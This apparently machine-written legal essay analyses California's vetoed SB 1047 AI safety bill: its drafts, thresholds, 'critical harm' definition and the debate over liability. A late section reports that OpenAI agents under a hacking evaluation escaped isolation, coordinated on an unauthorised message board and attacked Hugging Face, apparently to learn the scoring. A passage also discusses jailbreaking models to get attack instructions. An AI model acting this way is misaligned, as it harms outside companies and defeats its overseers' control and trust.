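# "Reasonable Assurance" and "Reasonable Care" in the Dispute over Liability under California's SB 1047

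## The bill, its drafts and the law of negligence in brief

In its final form, Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes that a model might cause or help someone cause, such as weapons attacks with mass casualties or ruinous cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means that they proposed it or formally backed it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research non-profit), Economic Security California Action (which campaigns on inequality and corporate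 power) and Encode Justice (a youth-led group working on AI policy).

The Senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. No court ever interpreted its phrases, so arguments about their meaning can draw only on the drafts and on what similar phrases mean elsewhere in the law.

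### Whom the bill covered

Almost everything in the bill depended on the term "covered model". Under the final text, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The developer estimated this cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable. A company could also become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data), if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations but not those for cost, which would rise only with inflation.

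These were high thresholds for 2024. In a June staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had taken roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to meet the bill's threshold. A start-up that built an application on another company's model had no developer duties.

The first version of the bill, the February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), contained no dollar figure. It also covered models that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" to those above the compute threshold. Since the cost of reaching a given level of performance tends to fall, a small company might eventually have been covered without ever spending $100 million. The worry about start-ups therefore had a basis in the February wording, but the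 $100 million floor, which was in the text by 5 June, removed most of that basis.

The bill called copies and lightly modified versions of a covered model "covered model derivatives", and the original developer kept some responsibility for them. The final definition lists fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this means a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a covered model nor, unless it falls under another heading, a derivative. The wording that the Assembly committee proposed in June had no such figure in either definition, and the drafters seem to have added the same phrase to both, probably by mistake.

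The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, adopt a written safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill also required the developer to have an outside auditor check its compliance every year from 2026, and to report any safety incident to the state Attorney General within 72 hours.

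Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking these duties. The law firm Benesch read an early draft the same way. Separate whistleblower provisions allowed employees to ask a court for an injunction. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had separate duties, mainly to identify their customers. A member of the public injured by a model would still have had to sue under ordinary California law.

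### The people arguing about it

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, was among the bill's most persistent critics and argued that it would make developers answerable for almost anything people did with their models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, went through the bill clause by clause and argued that many objections rested on misreadings. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answered critics on the sponsors' behalf. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed the bill from the spring, when CalChamber (2024) called its requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that the federal government was already addressing the matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for amendments, and lawmakers accepted some of them in mid-August, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends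 AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024).

The legislature's own staff took part in the dispute. In the Assembly committee's analysis, they described the requirements as "not onerous" and complained of the "misconception" around them. The analysis is a good guide to what each amendment changed, but it is less reliable on whether the critics had a point.

### The drafts

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions of the bill: the text as introduced, ten amended texts, and the enrolled text sent to the governor. The table tracks the disputed terms across versions. For 20 June, it uses the wording that the Assembly committee proposed two days earlier.

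| Date in 2024 | Stage | What the developer had to guard against | Standard | Link between model and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced in the Senate | "Hazardous capability" | "Reasonably exclude" for the safety determination; "reasonable assurance" for the protocol | Model "used to enable" a harm |
| 20 March; 8, 16 and 30 April; 16 May | Senate amendments | "Hazardous capability" | As in February, at least until 16 April | As in February |
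| 5 June | Assembly amendment | "Hazardous capability" | "Reasonable assurance" for both, defined as less than certainty | As in February |
| 20 June | Assembly amendment | "Unreasonable risk" of a "critical harm" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Causing or enabling" |
| 3 July | Assembly amendment | "Critical harm" | "Reasonable assurance" | Enabling still sufficient |
| 19 and 22 August | Assembly amendments | "Unreasonable risk" of a "critical harm" | "Reasonable care" | "Causing or materially enabling" in the final text |
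| 28 and 29 August | Passed by Assembly, then Senate | Same | Same | Same |
| 29 September | Vetoed | | | |

Some of the terms are older than the table suggests. "Critical harm" was already in the February bill, but only as a label for the harms listed under "hazardous capability"; the June amendments made it the central term. "Unreasonable risk" was also in the February bill, which required developers to refrain from training or releasing a model while there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. "Reasonable care" was new in August, when it replaced "reasonable assurance".

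Many of the disputes over SB 1047 arose when critics used the wording of one draft to criticise another. For example, a Chamber of Commerce letter that the Assembly committee's staff quoted in June complained of a "catch-22" in which a developer could not train a model before determining that it qualified for a "limited duty exemption", and could not determine that without training it. The letter used the vocabulary of the 5 June text, but the compulsory determination belonged to the drafts of February and March. The California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024 had already replaced "shall" with "may", and a developer that claimed no exemption could train its model once it had taken the listed precautions.

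Supporters and reporters also mixed up drafts of SB 1047, so any statement about what the bill required needs a date. The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, defines a covered model in one place by both operations and cost, as the bill did in June, and in another by operations "and other models with similar capabilities", as it did in the spring. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* could leave readers thinking that the August amendments had ended the Attorney General's power to sue developers, but the final text keeps that power.

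### Negligence, strict liability and penalties

Negligence law makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. California's general rule is in section 1714 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872. In its April analysis of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed as existing law that people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person".

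Suppose a man keeps a dog in a garden beside a road. He knows that the latch on the gate is broken and does nothing about it. The dog runs out, and a cyclist swerves to avoid it, falls and breaks her wrist. To win compensation she has to establish four things:

- **Duty.** He owed her care. That is easy here, since anyone who keeps a dog beside a public road has to think of the people using it.
- **Breach.** He fell short of that care, because a reasonable person in his place would have mended the latch.
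- **Causation.** With a working latch the dog would have stayed in the garden, and an accident of this sort is what the latch is there to prevent.
- **Damage.** She has medical bills, lost wages and a good deal of pain. Had she kept her balance and ridden on, he would have been just as careless and would have owed her nothing.

Breach is often the hard part, because care costs something and nobody can remove every risk. Learned Hand, a federal judge, gave the best-known account of the trade-off in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A person is negligent, on his account, if

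B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If a new latch costs $20 and would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected loss is $100 and leaving the gate broken is negligent. If the only remedy were a $5,000 wall, it would not be. California juries do not work through this sum; judges tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula does help with the phrase "unreasonable risk". A small risk can be unreasonable if it is cheap to remove, and a larger one can be reasonable if removing it would cost more than it is worth.

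Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove breach. If the same dog bites a passer-by, California's dog-bite statute makes the owner pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone and he had taken every sensible precaution. The victim still has to show that the dog bit her and that the bite hurt her. A strict rule for AI would make a developer pay for the harm its model caused, however well it had tested the model. Someone who says that a developer would be liable for almost anything done with its model is describing a similar rule, or perhaps a harsher one, since it would cover harm that other people chose to do.

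The money can also take two forms. Damages compensate the victim, so the dog's owner would pay the cyclist the amount of her loss, as measured by the court. A civil penalty is money that a person owes the state for breaking a statute, which sets the amount. If the law set a $500 civil penalty for letting a dog run loose, the owner could owe it even if nobody fell, and the cyclist would receive none of it. The final text of SB 1047 allowed for both, and it tied a developer's penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one, at 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million, regardless of the victims' losses.

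### Creating liability or describing it

The dispute is about whether the bill created new liability or described liability that already existed. If "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" required of AI developers only what section 1714 requires of everyone, the bill mostly restated an existing duty and added paperwork and a public enforcer. If either phrase required more, or if the bill made developers liable for misuse for which negligence law would have held only the wrongdoer liable, it created new liability. The answer may differ between the February and August versions of the bill.

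The committee analyses do not settle the matter. Senate staff listed section 1714 among the existing laws relevant to the bill, but the Assembly committee's June list of existing law names only provisions about state agencies. Every draft did go beyond an ordinary negligence claim, which allows damages only after someone has been harmed, because a developer's duties under SB 1047 began before it trained the model.

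## "Hazardous capability" and the duty to rule it out

In the February draft, a developer's duties depended on whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability" in the model it planned to train. Dean Ball argued that no developer could honestly do so. He misread parts of the bill, but some of the difficulty he described was real. In June, legislators dropped both the term and the exemption based on it.

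### The February definition

The February text of SB 1047 defined a hazardous capability as a covered model's capability "to be used to enable" any of four kinds of harm. The first was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with mass casualties. The second was at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was the same amount of damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The fourth was other threats of comparable severity.

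The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Suppose a group wants to make a nerve agent. A model that repeats a recipe from a library textbook helps them little, so repeating it is not a hazardous capability. Working out why a batch failed may well be one if the group would otherwise have needed a trained chemist. The text set no threshold for "significantly".

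The definition measured how much harder a harm would be to cause without any covered model, rather than without the particular model in question. Otherwise, two companies with equally dangerous models could each have argued that a criminal would have used the other's. Zvi Mowshowitz defended the wording for this reason, but he thought it could cover too much. Once covered models are ordinary office tools, almost any work is harder without them, including payroll at a firm that secretly makes weapons. He proposed a comparison with what the criminal could have done using covered models known to be safe. The 5 June draft made much the same change.

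A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. This made sense because a model's refusals alone are weak evidence that it is safe. A company may train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but a user with a copy of the model can often undo that with a little more training. However, the bill defined "posttraining modification" very broadly, to include further training of any amount, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software.

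### Two ways to comply

The bill let a developer make a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for later modification. The developer then certified its reasons to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties.

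A developer could make the determination before training if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark (a standard test of ability) than a model that already had a determination. It could also compare the new model with one the bill did not cover that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. The second comparison would have helped few companies, because the February bill also covered models that performed as well as those above the compute threshold. A developer with no suitable comparison could train its model under precautions, test it, and then make the determination.

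A developer that did not rule out a hazardous capability had to rely on safeguards. Before training, it had to take the precautions that the final bill kept, including security measures and a written protocol, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. Before release, it had to put in place "reasonable safeguards" to stop people from using a hazardous capability to cause a critical harm. It could neither train nor release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The February bill therefore allowed a company to sell access to a model with a hazardous capability if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

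The California Legislature's text of 16 April renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The bill had also added protection for honest mistakes since the February text. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

### Ball's argument

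Ball published Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* in the week that Wiener introduced the bill, with a warning that he was not a lawyer. His argument against the determination runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a model can help someone cause a catastrophe depends on how well the targets are defended, and a developer cannot know that for every piece of critical infrastructure.
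2. A request can look harmless and still serve an attack.
3. Developers can forecast a model's benchmark scores before they train it, but they cannot forecast every specific ability it will have.
4. So no developer can honestly exclude a hazardous capability, least of all one that plans to release an open model, since users can disable its safety features.

To show how a harmful request can look harmless, Ball imagined a hacker with poor English who tells a language model that he is the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and needs all staff to reset their passwords. The model writes a polished email. The hacker adds a malicious link, forges the director's address and sends it. Ball tried this on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, and it wrote the email. He also compared AI developers with Apple, which could not guarantee that a MacBook it had yet to build would never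 be used to cause substantial harm.

### How well the argument holds up

Ball's conclusion would have been fatal to the bill if a developer had needed the determination to train a model. Mowshowitz replied that the determination only exempted a developer from other duties. The February wording invited confusion, because it said that a developer "shall determine whether it can make" the determination. But this only required the developer to consider the question, and a developer that decided it could not make the determination could rely on safeguards instead.

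Ball acknowledged this alternative in Hyperdimensional, writing that models without a determination could exist, but "under the thumb of the State of California". His case therefore depends on the safeguards being too burdensome, and he described those less carefully. He quoted the release duties as unqualified commands to prevent people from causing critical harm with the model, omitting the opening reference to "reasonable safeguards and requirements" for that purpose. He also described a "regulatory process" before training, although the developer did not have to wait for any official's approval.

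The phishing email is a weak example. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the definition required a model to do more than play some part in a crime. People wrote phishing emails long before language models existed, and a hacker with poor English can ask a friend for help. Ball's own demonstration also counts against him, because he thought GPT-4 might fall below the compute threshold. If it did, the hacker could get his email without a covered model, and a covered model that wrote the same email would have added nothing. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4 might be covered because of its performance, but much weaker models can write a password reminder.

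The hacker in Ball's example also did the technical work himself, and he would still have had to use the stolen password to cause a disaster. A model that could do all of that for him would fit the definition well. The example does show that a developer looking for such a capability has to test what the model will do for a user who lies, because checking whether the model refuses openly criminal requests will not reveal the capability.

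Ball was right that defences matter. If a model could help someone shut down a city's water supply one year, and water companies then improve their security, the same model may be unable to do so the next. Whether a model has a hazardous capability therefore depends partly on its targets. But the bill did not require developers to examine every possible target. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, and a risk counted as foreseeable if a comparable developer or a recognised testing body had already identified it. A company that tested its model against typical systems and kept up with other people's findings would probably have met this standard. The developer also had to rule out that the model came close to having a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety, and the hard part would have been deciding what counted as close.

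The best part of Ball's argument is that a model is hard to judge before training, and Mowshowitz largely agreed. He thought a developer probably cannot know in advance that a model worth training will be safe. The benchmark comparison helped companies that were behind the leaders, though he worried that a developer could qualify by keeping its scores low on purpose. A company at the frontier had nothing to compare its model with. It could wait until it had a trained model to test, but the safeguards also required some forecasting, because before training the developer needed a protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the safeguards would be sufficient. This is easier than predicting everything a model will be able to do, because a company can plan for a bad case, but it still requires a judgement about a model that does not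 yet exist.

Ball made the strongest claim, that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz answered that most open models are adaptations of other developers' models, and the bill placed no duties on the developers of such derivatives. A company that trained an open model from scratch could also release it if the model fell outside the definition of a covered model, or if testing allowed the company to rule out a hazardous capability. It probably could not have openly released a model that had such a capability, because users could strip out the safeguards. Mowshowitz accepted this and thought it right. People who believed that the benefits of open release outweighed even that danger had a real reason to oppose the bill.

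The reply about derivatives also has a weakness, because the original developer had to allow for what others might make of its model. The February version of the bill set no limit on this. Someone could take a harmless model, train it with ten times the original computing power and produce a dangerous one that still counted as a derivative. Mowshowitz called for a cap, and the 5 June draft set one at 25 percent of the computing power used for the original training.

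In their June analysis, the California Legislature's committee staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety even against fine-tuning within the limit they were proposing, nearly a third of the original computing power. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of that training data. A change in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the figures support Ball's view that a developer would struggle to foresee what its model might become.

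### Capability and risk

A rule about capabilities concerns what a model could be used to do, while a rule about risk concerns how likely and how bad the harm would be, given who can use the model and what obstacles they face. A model that can help design a dangerous virus has that capability whether it runs on a locked server used by five vetted researchers or on a public website, but the risk is far greater on the website.

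Under the February bill, a developer could claim the exemption only if its model met the bill's test for capability. If the developer had no exemption, whether it could train or release the model depended on risk.

A company can test for many capabilities in a laboratory, and under the February bill a clear negative result ended most of its duties. Risk is harder to determine because it depends on users, safeguards and outside defences, all of which can change after release. But a risk standard deals better with Ball's point about targets. A capability test doesn't easily account for the security of waterworks, which lies outside the model, while a developer assessing risk would expect to estimate it.

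### Why the exemption went in June

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption at its 18 June hearing. Its staff objected that asking developers to assess a model "before it exists" was confusing, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that this created a catch-22. They also argued that the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them altogether.

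Neither reason is very convincing. Since April, developers had not been required to consider the exemption, and they could also claim it after training. On inherent risk, the same California Legislature analysis conceded that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". An exemption for models that had passed the tests would have dealt with that possibility. The committee instead let the Frontier Model Division adjust the compute threshold starting in 2027.

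The change removed the determination that Ball and the Chamber had called impossible, but it also made the bill apply more fully to harmless models. A developer that concluded from its tests that a model posed little danger would have had less to guard against, but would still have had to write a protocol, assess the risks, certify its compliance every year and, from 2028, hire an auditor.

The committee dropped the term "hazardous capability" at the same time, to simplify the bill's language. The staff rewrote the duties around an "unreasonable risk" of "causing or enabling a critical harm". They also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk, instead of requiring them to "refrain" from releasing it, because they feared that "refrain" might only require developers to try not to.

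The committee approved the amended bill by 8 votes to 0, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, and the Assembly amended the text on 20 June. The 5 June draft was therefore the last to define a hazardous capability. The wording that the staff proposed for the next draft seems to have kept one mention of "hazardous capabilities", in a clause about testing, without defining the term. In a July summary, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the ban on release entirely in terms of unreasonable risk and critical harm. It also noted that the ban covered commercial and public use, so its effect on companies that kept a model in-house was unclear.

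The committee also deleted the requirement that the harm be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. Its staff reasoned that the bill might not apply to a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could have picked up a knife instead. The bill's author and sponsors told the staff that the requirement was meant only for information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore substituted a narrower exception for harms that a model caused or enabled by giving out information "otherwise publicly accessible".

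This removed the best answer to Ball's phishing example. An email that a model has just written is not information anyone could have looked up, so the new exception would not obviously cover it. After 20 June, a developer would have had to argue that the email did not "enable" the attack, or that the risk of its model writing such an email was not unreasonable.

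## "Critical harm" and the $500 million figure

After June, a developer's duties under SB 1047 depended on the risk of a "critical harm", which most people who described the bill reduced to $500 million in damage. That figure applied to only two of the four kinds of critical harm. A developer that broke the rules could also owe a penalty over a far smaller loss, so $500 million was not the threshold for liability.

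### The four kinds of harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text sent to the governor, contains the final definition of "critical harm." A covered model or a derivative had to cause or materially enable the harm, and the harm had to fall into one of four categories.

| Kind of harm | How bad it had to be | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | None |
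| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | The model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it |
| Harm by a model acting largely on its own | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Limited human oversight, and conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it |
| Other grave harms to public safety and security | "Comparable severity" to the rest | None |

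A weapons attack therefore had to cause mass casualties to fall under the weapons heading. Suppose someone uses a model's help to spread radioactive material through a port. The workers get out in time, but the port closes for a year and businesses lose $5 billion. The attack could then count as a critical harm only if it was of "comparable severity" to the other harms. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), a summary for journalists, obscured this by combining the headings, so that "mass casualties and/or at least $500 million" seemed to apply to weapons too.

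The spring drafts had the opposite gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, their headings for cyberattacks and autonomous crime mentioned only the $500 million damage threshold. A cyberattack that cut power to several hospitals and killed 200 patients, but did $50 million in damage, could have qualified only under the last heading. Later amendments added mass casualties to both headings.

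The conditions in the right-hand column excluded many cases. "Critical infrastructure" meant systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this to mean more or less anything economically important, which is too broad. A large clothing retailer is economically important, but losing its website would not debilitate the state. The crime condition also excluded ordinary failures. A trading program that lost $600 million of its clients' money on bad bets would not cause a critical harm, but one that took the money by fraud could.

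The bill did not define "damage". Cyberattacks can cost far more in lost business than in repairs, so an attack might have reached $500 million only if lost sales counted.

### What the figure did

Many summaries made it sound as if the state could act only at the point of catastrophe. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that the Attorney General could sue if a company's AI caused a "catastrophic event". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said that the August amendments let the Attorney General sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. In the short version of his guide, Mowshowitz wrote that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm, and could otherwise only seek an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it).

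None of this matches section 22606 of the final text. The Attorney General could sue over any violation of the bill's requirements and seek an injunction before anyone was harmed. To win a civil penalty from a developer for breaking its safety duties, the Attorney General had to show that the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The clause set no minimum for the harm and did not mention critical harm.

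The $500 million figure helped define the harms developers had to guard against. Suppose a developer's protocol requires it to test whether a new model can attack water systems, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. Someone then uses the model to break into a small town's treatment plant. Twelve people fall ill and the repairs cost $3 million. Although this falls far short of a critical harm, the company had a duty to follow its protocol, and if the test would have revealed the problem, the violation led to bodily harm. The Attorney General could therefore have sought a penalty.

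The company's lawyers might have replied that a duty to prevent catastrophes does not extend to preventing twelve cases of illness. Defendants in negligence cases sometimes win because the harm that occurred was of a different kind from the harm that made their conduct careless. Here, though, the harm differs from the feared catastrophe mainly in scale, and the penalty clause covered any bodily harm.

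The definition still protected developers from penalties for most everyday accidents. If a model gave a nurse the wrong dose and a patient died, the death alone would not show a violation, because the safety duties covered critical harms. By contrast, a company that published its protocol a month late would have broken the rules, even though it would be hard to identify anyone the delay had hurt.

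Later in the same guide, Mowshowitz quoted the penalty clause in full and described it more accurately, as requiring harm or an imminent risk. He also noted that the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm occurred, which contradicts Brookings, though he thought it would be hard to get one. The supporters' page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* correctly included imminent threats but otherwise described enforcement as following "severe harm", a condition that is not in the clause. Fortune (2024) came closest to explaining the role of the $500 million figure correctly. It presented property damage of that amount as an example of what companies had to take reasonable care to avoid, but left out the conditions about infrastructure and crime.

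The mistake made the bill look milder than it was. Critics had more reason than these summaries suggest to fear that a developer that broke one of its duties could face a large penalty after a fairly small accident.

### "Comparable severity"

The last category, harms of "comparable severity", had no number of its own. JD Supra's legal overview, *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, called the whole definition "expansive", and this category is the best evidence for that. If "comparable severity" meant comparable cost, a million phishing scams that took $500 each would qualify. Several years of minor medical errors by a model that many hospitals used might also qualify.

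The rest of the definition makes it hard to argue that the last heading covered every loss of $500 million. Under the infrastructure heading, damage of that size counted only if it resulted from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. That condition would be pointless if any loss of that size counted under the last heading, and courts avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. They also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those already on it. The last heading also required a grave harm to "public safety and security", a phrase that does not naturally describe a lot of small thefts.

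A judge could still have held that the other headings only named harms that counted automatically, and that any harm a jury found about as bad also counted. A single fraud that emptied a large pension fund might then have qualified. The contaminated port probably would have qualified under either reading. The heading might also have covered a model that wrote destructive software for a human attacker, if a court decided that a computer program was not a set of "precise instructions".

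The heading did not cover every costly harm, but its limits were uncertain and developers had to plan around them. The Board of Frontier Models, the nine-member state body that the final bill would have created, could have published guidance on preventing critical harms. But Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody, including a court, would have had to follow it.

### "Precise instructions"

Dean Ball objected to this phrase in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, which he wrote after the August changes. He described "providing precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm under the bill. He argued that, depending on what "precise instructions" meant, users could already jailbreak nearly every model (trick it into ignoring its safety training) into providing them. Courts would decide the meaning, and he thought their decisions would be unpredictable.

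Ball left out half of the definition. Giving instructions for an attack was not a critical harm unless an attack followed and caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. If a researcher jailbreaks a model, gets it to explain how to attack a power station and posts the answer online as a warning, there is no critical harm unless someone carries out such an attack.

A jailbreak would still have mattered, because the developer's duties were about risk, and refusals do little to reduce risk if simple tricks can defeat them. A model that only repeats standard advice about default passwords adds little danger even when jailbroken. But if a model can find an unknown flaw in a power station's control software and explain how to exploit it, the ease of jailbreaking is a good reason to delay the release.

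Ball was right that the word "precise" left a wide grey area. A general account of how ransomware works is not precise, and working attack code with the network address of a particular pumping station surely is. A list of known weaknesses in a common type of pump controller could be either. But the phrase "precise instructions" narrowed the bill, because the spring version of this heading did not specify what form a model's help had to take. Deleting the phrase because it was vague would have exposed developers to more liability.

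### "Mass casualties"

Three of the four headings referred to mass casualties, but the bill didn't specify how many casualties that meant. The word "casualties" normally includes injured people as well as the dead. Emergency services often call an event a mass casualty incident when its victims overwhelm local ambulances and hospitals, which might take a dozen people in a rural county and several hundred in Los Angeles. A court could have adopted that meaning or chosen a fixed number.

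The gap makes little difference for weapons. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping someone release nerve gas will take the same precautions whether the threshold is 20 victims or 200. It matters more for a cyberattack that shuts down a dialysis clinic and kills nine patients, because the property damage would be far below $500 million. The last heading had the same problem, because it covered harms of "comparable severity" to an undefined number of deaths.

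### Information an ordinary person could find

The definition excluded harm from information that a model gave out if that information was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. The June draft already had an exception for publicly accessible information, but the final wording narrowed it by adding "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person." For example, a paper in a specialist archive may be public but not reasonably accessible to most people.

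Some defenders of the bill overstated its exclusion when they said that public information did not count. Information can be easy to find but hard to understand. Anyone can download a paper on how a virus spreads between ferrets, but most people could not follow it. Suppose a model explains the paper step by step to someone planning an attack. Whether the exclusion applies depends on whether the relevant information is the paper, which was already accessible, or the explanation, which an ordinary person could not have found anywhere else.

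One objection to the second reading is that it would hold a model's developer to a stricter standard than a teacher. A lecturer who posts clear microbiology videos online would not normally be responsible if one viewer out of millions built a weapon, so it seems odd to hold a developer responsible for an equally clear explanation. But unlike a video, a model can answer one person's follow-up questions, and the police would want to question a human tutor who did that for a student who was obviously making a weapon.

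Mowshowitz read the exclusion in developers' favor. In his view, information counted against a model only if it was unavailable from any source other than a covered model, and he treated every AI model that existed in August 2024 as one of those other sources. The text supports him on the second point, since it ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as alternative sources. The exclusion would therefore have grown over time. As training costs fell, models below the $100 million threshold would have become better at explaining technical papers, so more of what a covered model could explain would have been available elsewhere.

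The exclusion applied only to information in a model's output. If a model carried out an attack itself, the developer could not rely on the fact that the technique was in a textbook.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in 2026 is a harder test of the definition than the hypothetical cases debated in 2024. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that a large group of its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. The agents were being evaluated on their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, investigated separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, were exchanging messages on an unauthorised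 board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

SB 1047 never became law, so applying it to this case is purely an exercise in interpretation. It also requires assuming that the agents ran on covered models.

The heading for autonomous crime fits best. METR's account suggests that the agents acted with little human oversight. A person who knowingly breaks into a company's computers without permission commits a crime under California's Penal Code. The bill's test was whether the conduct would be a crime "if committed by a human", so a court would not have had to decide whether software can intend anything. The parties might still have disputed whether a crime of acting "knowingly" requires intent, and whether intruders who only read or copy files cause property damage or loss.

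The missing element is the amount of harm. Without mass casualties, the break-in would have had to cause $500 million in damage, which is a huge sum for a three-day intrusion at one company. Unless losses on that scale come to light, it was not a critical harm under this heading.

The infrastructure category has the same threshold, and it also requires that the loss be debilitating for California's economy or safety. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that losing it would have that effect. The last category does not help either, because it requires harm about as severe as the others do.

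Even so, the bill would probably have applied in other ways. It required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours. Such incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Hundreds of agents escaping their test environment and attacking a real company would be strong evidence of increased risk. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, so the deadline would have fallen on 23 July at the latest.

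A penalty would also have been possible, but only if OpenAI had broken one of its duties. The ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation", and the agents were being evaluated. The Attorney General could have argued that this evaluation was not reasonable, or relied on the duties that began before training, which included reasonable protections against misuse. If the Attorney General had proved a violation, harm to Hugging Face's property would have been enough for a penalty, even though the loss was far below $500 million.

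### The thresholds in later laws

Legislators later changed several of these terms. Scott Wiener's next bill on the subject, SB 53, became California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year. Both laws now use the term "catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds.

| Text | Casualties | Loss | What may be added together |
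|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage, under two headings | For cyberattacks, one attack or a series |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident |
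| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident |

The July figures for SB 53 come from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The summary refers to "more than 100 deaths", but the definition also counted serious injuries. The lower casualty figure is in the committee's later analysis and in Counsel Stack's copy of the current code.

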